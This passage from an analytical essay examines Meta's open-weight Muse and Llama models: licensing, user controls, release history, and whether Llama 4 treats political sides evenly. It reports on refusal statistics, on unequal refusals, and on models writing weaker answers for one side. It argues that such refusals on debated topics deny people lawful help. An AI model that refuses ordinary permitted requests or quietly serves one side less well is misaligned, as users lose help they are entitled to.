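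The revenue rule would not affect the Brisbane group directly, but it could affect the companies the group rents from. Few small developers will buy two high-end desktops, let alone a training server, so most will use a hosting company. The larger hosting companies need Meta's agreement, which gives Meta some influence over the most common way of using the model. Seven platforms offered the model on the day of release, so the rule has not kept it off the market.

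Muse Glimmer has none of these restrictions. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that permits commercial use and modification without a revenue limit.

These limits are legal, not technical, so someone who runs the weights at home can ignore them, and Meta would rarely find out. Organizations such as newspapers, schools and hospitals will generally obey them, and such organizations build many of the products that other people use.

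### People who use the finished product

Someone who talks to Meta's assistant in WhatsApp or Instagram cannot do any of this. They can shape its behavior only through their messages and the app's settings, even if the weights of a similar model are available for download.

Meta gives end users some control, through settings, over Muse, the personal agent it introduced in September 2026, which has the same name as the family of models. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system called Sentinel, which controls the agent's access to the internet and connected services. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Users can let the agent read from a service but not write to it, and can limit a permission to a particular task.

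Users can also stop Meta from using the requests they send to its models, which it may do by default. The agent works on a virtual machine, a private workspace on Meta's computers. Meta planned to release a version by the end of 2026 that would prevent the company from seeing what happens inside the virtual machine.

These controls are useful, for example to let an agent read email but not send it. But the controls govern what the agent may do and what Meta may see. They don't change how the agent answers a question about immigration or gun laws. In his essay, Zuckerberg promises an agent that shares a person's goals and values, which takes more than respecting their permissions.

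End users of other companies' products are in much the same position, except that a different company is in charge. If the Brisbane group fixes the Xi refusal, everyone who uses its app benefits without knowing there was a problem. If it doesn't, users can complain or find another app.

Open weights do help end users indirectly, by letting more developers build more kinds of products. For example, a community group can build an app for protest flyers even if Meta never does. This gives users a choice between products, as in LeCun's comparison with newspapers. That choice can be very valuable, but only if somebody builds the product a person wants and that person hears about it.

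### Future releases

Once a user downloads a model, Meta cannot alter or recall that copy, which makes the user's control unusually secure in this respect. Other organizations also republish the weights, so people could still get the model if Meta took down its page. For example, Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a copy converted for use with other software, and it includes a version that stores each parameter in roughly four bits.

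A copy gets old, however, as newer models overtake it. Developers who want to keep up need new releases, and Meta decides whether to make them. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Its releases over the following 15 months were uneven:

| Date | Model | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta withheld them |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark, with paid access for developers | Meta still withheld them |
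| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta withheld them at first |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone could download them under Apache 2.0 |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta would not say whether it would release them |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Anyone could download them under the Muse Model License |
| By October 21, 2026 | Muse Wonder | Meta intended to withhold them |

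Zuckerberg announced at the start that the Muse family would include open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported, and Meta kept that promise within about four months. But developers could not plan around it. In July, Meta would not let outside platforms such as OpenRouter offer Muse Spark for the time being, according to Quartz (2026). Meta later would not say whether it would open version 1.3, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. In October, it listed OpenRouter among the platforms for Muse Spark Open. A company choosing a model in September could not have known that a closely related model, built on the same base model, would be free to download six weeks later.

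Meta gives safety as one reason for caution. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, checked the model against the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework, and reported that the model met them. Kitson reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, mentioned security and performance when discussing the company's approach in October. The safety argument is reasonable for a more capable model and consistent with the safety exception in Zuckerberg's essay.

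Meta may also keep its best model closed for financial reasons. It began charging developers for access to Muse Spark in July, and a free download of its best model would compete with that business. The license rule for large hosting companies also fits this explanation. Either motive would lead Meta to keep its strongest model closed and open a weaker or older one, so it is unclear from the releases which matters more.

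Developers who distrust Meta can use someone else's open model, and several of the best come from China. In the benchmark results Meta published with Muse Spark Open, three Chinese models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8) beat it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test. Kimi K3 scored 85 to Muse Spark Open's 76.4. Muse Spark Open came first on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can pick the right software tools for a task. SiliconANGLE also listed American alternatives from Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia, but both scored about half as high as Meta's model or lower on a test of agents.

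This competition is a good answer to the worry about Meta's future releases, because if Meta stopped publishing weights, developers would lose one strong supplier but still have others. Switching takes work, since developers cannot transfer fine-tuning changes directly from one model to another, but they can reuse their training examples.

Switching to another company's model does less to address the worry about defaults than the worry about dependence on Meta. In the Oversight Board's study, DeepSeek-V3 gave an opinion favorable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its usable answers about China, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. Neither model would tell a user that there were good reasons to protest against the authorities. The Brisbane group could become independent of Meta by moving from Llama to DeepSeek, but it would still have to find and change DeepSeek's defaults before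 its app could serve people protesting against Beijing.

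## Llama 4 and the aim of presenting both sides

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 Herd* (the independent summary from 2026 has the same title), Meta wrote that all leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and blamed the types of training data available on the internet. Meta wanted to remove this bias and make sure that Llama could "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". It also wanted the model to answer more questions and not favor some views over others.

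### Meta's figures

Meta reported three results:

- Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3.
- Unequal refusals, where a model presumably declines one side's request but answers the other's, made up less than 1% on a set of debated questions.
- Llama 4 answered with a "strong political lean" about as often as xAI's Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3.

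Meta did not publish the prompts, the scoring method or the answers. It did not explain who or what judged the answers' lean, which Llama 4 model it tested, or whether it used a system prompt. "Half as often" could mean a drop from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%, and Meta did not report which way the remaining answers leaned.

The figure for unequal refusals is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how often the model refuses at all. Suppose Meta tested 1,000 pairs of opposed requests, or 2,000 prompts. If the model refused 2% of the prompts, up to 40 pairs could be unequal, so a result below 1%, or fewer than 10 pairs, would be real evidence of balance. If it refused only 0.4%, there would be eight refusals, and the result would stay below 1% even if all eight were of conservative requests.

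Meta published little about the training behind these results. The *Meta Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, credited Meta for describing the tone it wanted, which was less "preachy" and moralizing. The report gave Meta no credit for disclosing the mix of sources in Llama 4's data, the instructions for people who wrote training examples, or the behaviors Meta permits and prohibits. Outsiders therefore don't know what Meta counted as a balanced answer.

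### Equal refusals, unequal answers

A model can refuse both sides equally and still help one side more. Suppose a tester gives a model four pairs of opposed requests, and it answers all eight:

| Paired requests | Answer to the left-leaning request | Answer to the right-leaning request | Type of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays for and against a rifle ban | States each argument as fact | Puts "critics claim" before each argument | Framing |
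| Speeches for admitting more or fewer immigrants | Covers jobs and public finances | Covers jobs but leaves out public finances | Selection |
| Letters against and for a voter ID law | Makes the case and stops | Makes the case, then urges the reader to think about fairness | Normative |
| Memos for raising or freezing the minimum wage | Treats a raise as the only serious option | Calls both options reasonable | Structural |

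The four types come from *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which uses them to classify answers that favor one side. In this invented example, the model never refuses, so the rate of unequal refusals is also zero, but the conservative user gets the weaker text every time. If two of the pairs favored the conservative user instead, the model's average lean might be zero as well, even though each pair would still be unequal.

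A tester has to compare the two answers directly to catch such differences. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a model to score each pair from 0 (equal treatment) to 2 (clear or frequent bias) and record which side gained. Meta's count of answers with a "strong" lean could easily miss the milder differences in the table.

### The suggested system prompt

Meta's suggested system prompt for Llama 4 forbids the model from refusing political requests and tells it that it can help users express their opinions, but doesn't instruct it to present both sides.

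The prompt also bans phrases that imply moral superiority, including "it's unethical to" and "it's worth noting". Banning "it's unethical to" should reduce lecturing. But writers often use "it's worth noting" to introduce a fact that complicates their argument, so banning it could make some answers more one-sided.

These instructions suit a person who wants an essay against the rifle ban with no rebuttal, but they give the model little guidance when someone asks whether the ban would reduce deaths, the kind of question where presenting both sides matters most.

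Meta advises developers to customize the prompt. A campaign office could tell the model to argue only for its candidate, and a civics teacher could add a line asking for the best case for each side. Meta's figures may not apply to the model under either prompt.

### Independent tests

The most direct test of paired requests is *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Meta's competitor Anthropic. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers in each pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

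Llama 4 Maverick, which Anthropic ran with its system prompt, scored 66% for even-handedness, the lowest of the six models. GPT-5 scored 89% and the others between 94% and 97%. Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, which suggests that Meta's figure of less than 2% does not hold for everything people ask about politics. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because the companies used different prompts, and a model may refuse to write a partisan joke more readily than it refuses to answer a question.

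Anthropic has an interest in the result. It designed the test around qualities that it trains Claude to have, and used Claude as the grader. But it published the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone, including Meta, can repeat the test. It also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

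The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers when one only said that the issue was complex, or when one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude marked such pairs down. The 66% therefore depends partly on how strict the grader is, but a user who asked for an essay and got a remark about complexity would probably agree with Claude. Anthropic did not report which political side Llama 4 favored.

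Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth used people instead of models as judges. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant, but Democrats also perceived one in models from seven of the eight companies.

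Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (2025) placed Meta's models in the middle of the range but still left of neutral. The researchers combined each company's models, so the score does not apply to Llama 4 alone. The study also measured perceived bias, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it.

Its results for Grok make Meta's comparison less reassuring. People rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's. Hall reported in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok ranked as the most left-leaning in a second round in late summer 2025. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites other tests with conflicting results. Some put Grok with the left-leaning majority, and one found it the only right-leaning model of eight. Unless Meta publishes its test, it is unclear which way a model that matches Grok leans.

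A third approach is to give models political questionnaires. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) used twelve established scales and found a modest liberal lean in Meta AI, which ran on Llama 4. Meta AI scored exactly in the middle on one of them, a ten-question index from the Pew Research Center. This result is compatible with Anthropic's, because a model's questionnaire answers may not predict how it writes an essay.

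Independent researchers do not appear to have published a comparable test of the Muse models. The Oversight Board ran its study of political criticism in March 2026, a month before Meta released the first Muse model.

### Where the lean comes from

Meta attributed the lean to the internet, and there is good evidence that training data contributes. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open models, none of them Meta's. The bulk text the models learned from first contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The researchers then compared the positions in the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the models already showed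 this pattern before post-training.

This does not prove that the data caused the lean, because the collections of bulk text were so similar in their politics (their average pairwise correlation was 0.96) that a model trained on one would probably match the others too. Ceron and colleagues also caution that changing the data might not change a model's positions proportionally.

Their findings on post-training fit Meta's explanation less well. They had post-training data for only one model, OLMo 3. Political material made up a smaller share of this data than of the bulk text, but it was more lopsided, with about 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the supervised fine-tuning examples. A developer chooses these examples, so it cannot attribute their balance simply to what is available online.

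Neuman and colleagues compared a small Llama 3.1 model before and after Meta's post-training and found that the later version was 11% more liberal on average. That average depends heavily on the sexism scale. Without it, the difference is about 3%. On four of the twelve scales, the model became more conservative. The earlier version strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale, which may be due more to a tendency to agree with statements than to a political view.

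*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analyzed 88,110 answers from 11 models and also found that models with instruction training generally leaned further left, though its measurements were often unstable. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), David Rozado found a slight lean in models without such training and considered its source an open question. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit by Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, scored closed models as much more culturally progressive than open-weight ones. Such a large gap would be surprising if internet text alone explained models' political leanings, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

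Meta's explanation is therefore probably right about part of the lean. It leaves out post-training, which Meta controls most directly.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

LeCun's point that people disagree about what counts as bias applies to Meta's own announcement, because a model could be unbiased in at least three ways. It could refuse requests from each side equally often, avoid taking a side, or follow the evidence even when the evidence favors one side. A model can do all three on many questions, but not on every question.

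Within weeks, GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organization, reported one such case, in which Llama 4 mentioned conversion therapy, the attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. According to Gay Sonoma's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy* (2025), the model wrote that "some individuals explore" the practice, recommended several providers, and added that the practice was controversial.

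The model did not refuse, so the answer raises no problem of unequal refusals. On the surface, it also avoided taking a side by offering an option and noting the controversy, but it did not follow the evidence. GLAAD told Axios, for *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), that all major medical, psychiatric and psychological organizations have condemned conversion therapy. Calling it "controversial" suggests that experts are divided, when the division is mainly political.

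GLAAD's report is evidence that Llama 4 gave a bad answer. It is weaker evidence that the new training caused that answer, because it does not establish how often Llama 4 gave such answers or whether Llama 3.3 would have done the same.

A better answer would separate the medical question from the political one. If someone asks whether conversion therapy works, the model should explain that medical bodies reject it as ineffective and harmful. If someone asks whether a government should ban it, the model can set out arguments about protecting young people, religious freedom and the limits of state power. Meta doesn't make this distinction in its stated goal of not favoring some views over others. Hall makes a similar distinction, and recalls that Google's Gemini once declined to judge whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more.

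Neuman and colleagues object to the word "bias." They argue that holding a political position is different from treating people unfairly, and that a model's mild liberal lean is a finding about human writing, not an error to correct. This is a reasonable defense of the researchers' models as objects of study, but it is less convincing for an assistant with a billion users, many of whom did not ask for its opinion.

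### Criticism, support and political pressure

Several critics thought Meta was addressing the wrong bias. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* (2025) contrasted Meta's concern about left-leaning answers with a large body of research on AI systems that discriminate by race, gender and nationality. The Present Age's *Meta's Right Turn* argued that "fixing bias" in this case meant embracing it. A company could work on both problems, but Meta's announcement gave figures only for political bias.

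Another critic, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios that the change was "a pretty blatant ideological play" to please the Trump administration. The timing makes this plausible, but Meta could have made the model fairer even if its motive was political. Axios also pointed to a 2023 study in which an earlier Llama model gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models tested. That result is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that all leading models had leaned left.

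Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI did not see why Meta would advertise fewer refusals, since refusals are an important part of a usable model. His argument is convincing for dangerous requests, but Meta's figure covered debated political topics, where a refusal often denies someone lawful help. It is more convincing when a request rests on a falsehood, because a model that rarely refuses then has to be good at correcting people, and Meta's prompt discourages some of the usual ways of doing so.

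Hall, a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters, considers political slant in AI a real problem. The Stanford results suggest that Meta's change was too small for many users. Meta wrote that it had more work to do.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order came three months after Meta's announcement, so it could not have caused the original change, but it gave companies that sell to the government another reason to continue.

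In August 2025, Meta settled a lawsuit with Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who had sued because Meta's assistant falsely linked him to the January 6 attack on the Capitol. As part of the settlement, he became an adviser to Meta on reducing political bias in its AI. The false statement would have been just as wrong about a progressive activist. A conservative adviser may well notice slights against conservatives that Meta's staff overlook, but Meta would need other advisers to notice errors that disfavor progressives.

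### Choosing a default for people who want to choose

When Meta trained Llama 4 to present both sides, it made a political choice for everyone who uses the model unchanged. This is in tension with its view that users should shape a model's behavior, especially since Zuckerberg objects in his 2026 essay to agents that share their maker's values.

Meta can fairly reply that some default is unavoidable and that an even-handed one leaves users the most freedom to shape the model. Suppose one group builds a campaign app in favor of the rifle ban and another builds one against it. If the model leans left, the second group must first correct the lean through instructions or fine-tuning, which gives the first group an advantage. With an even-handed model, both groups have about the same amount of work to do. Anthropic has a similar policy for its closed models. It aims for even-handedness in its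 own products but lets developers configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage rules.

End users usually cannot reconfigure the model, so the case for even-handed answers depends on whether users want them. The Stanford study suggests they do. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they saw them as unslanted, and a simple instruction to be neutral made many models' answers seem less biased. This supports Meta's choice for Llama 4. It also raises a doubt about the later essay, because people who prefer unslanted answers may not want an agent that shares their politics.

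A weakness of the reply is that somebody still has to decide which questions have two sides and what those sides are. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles in 1996 with support from both main parties, so an app in Brisbane that gave equal weight to the two American positions on gun control would misrepresent the local debate. Hall adds that neutral answers can favor the status quo. Someone who wants to abolish the death penalty may not see an answer that only notes the lack of consensus as neutral.

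Llama 4 also doesn't meet the standard that would justify the reply. If the model writes a less thorough essay for one side, users on that side get less help making their case than their opponents do, and they will rarely see the other essay to compare. Meta could help developers correct this by publishing its test prompts, grading rules and definition of a balanced answer, which would show them the political choices Meta had made for them.
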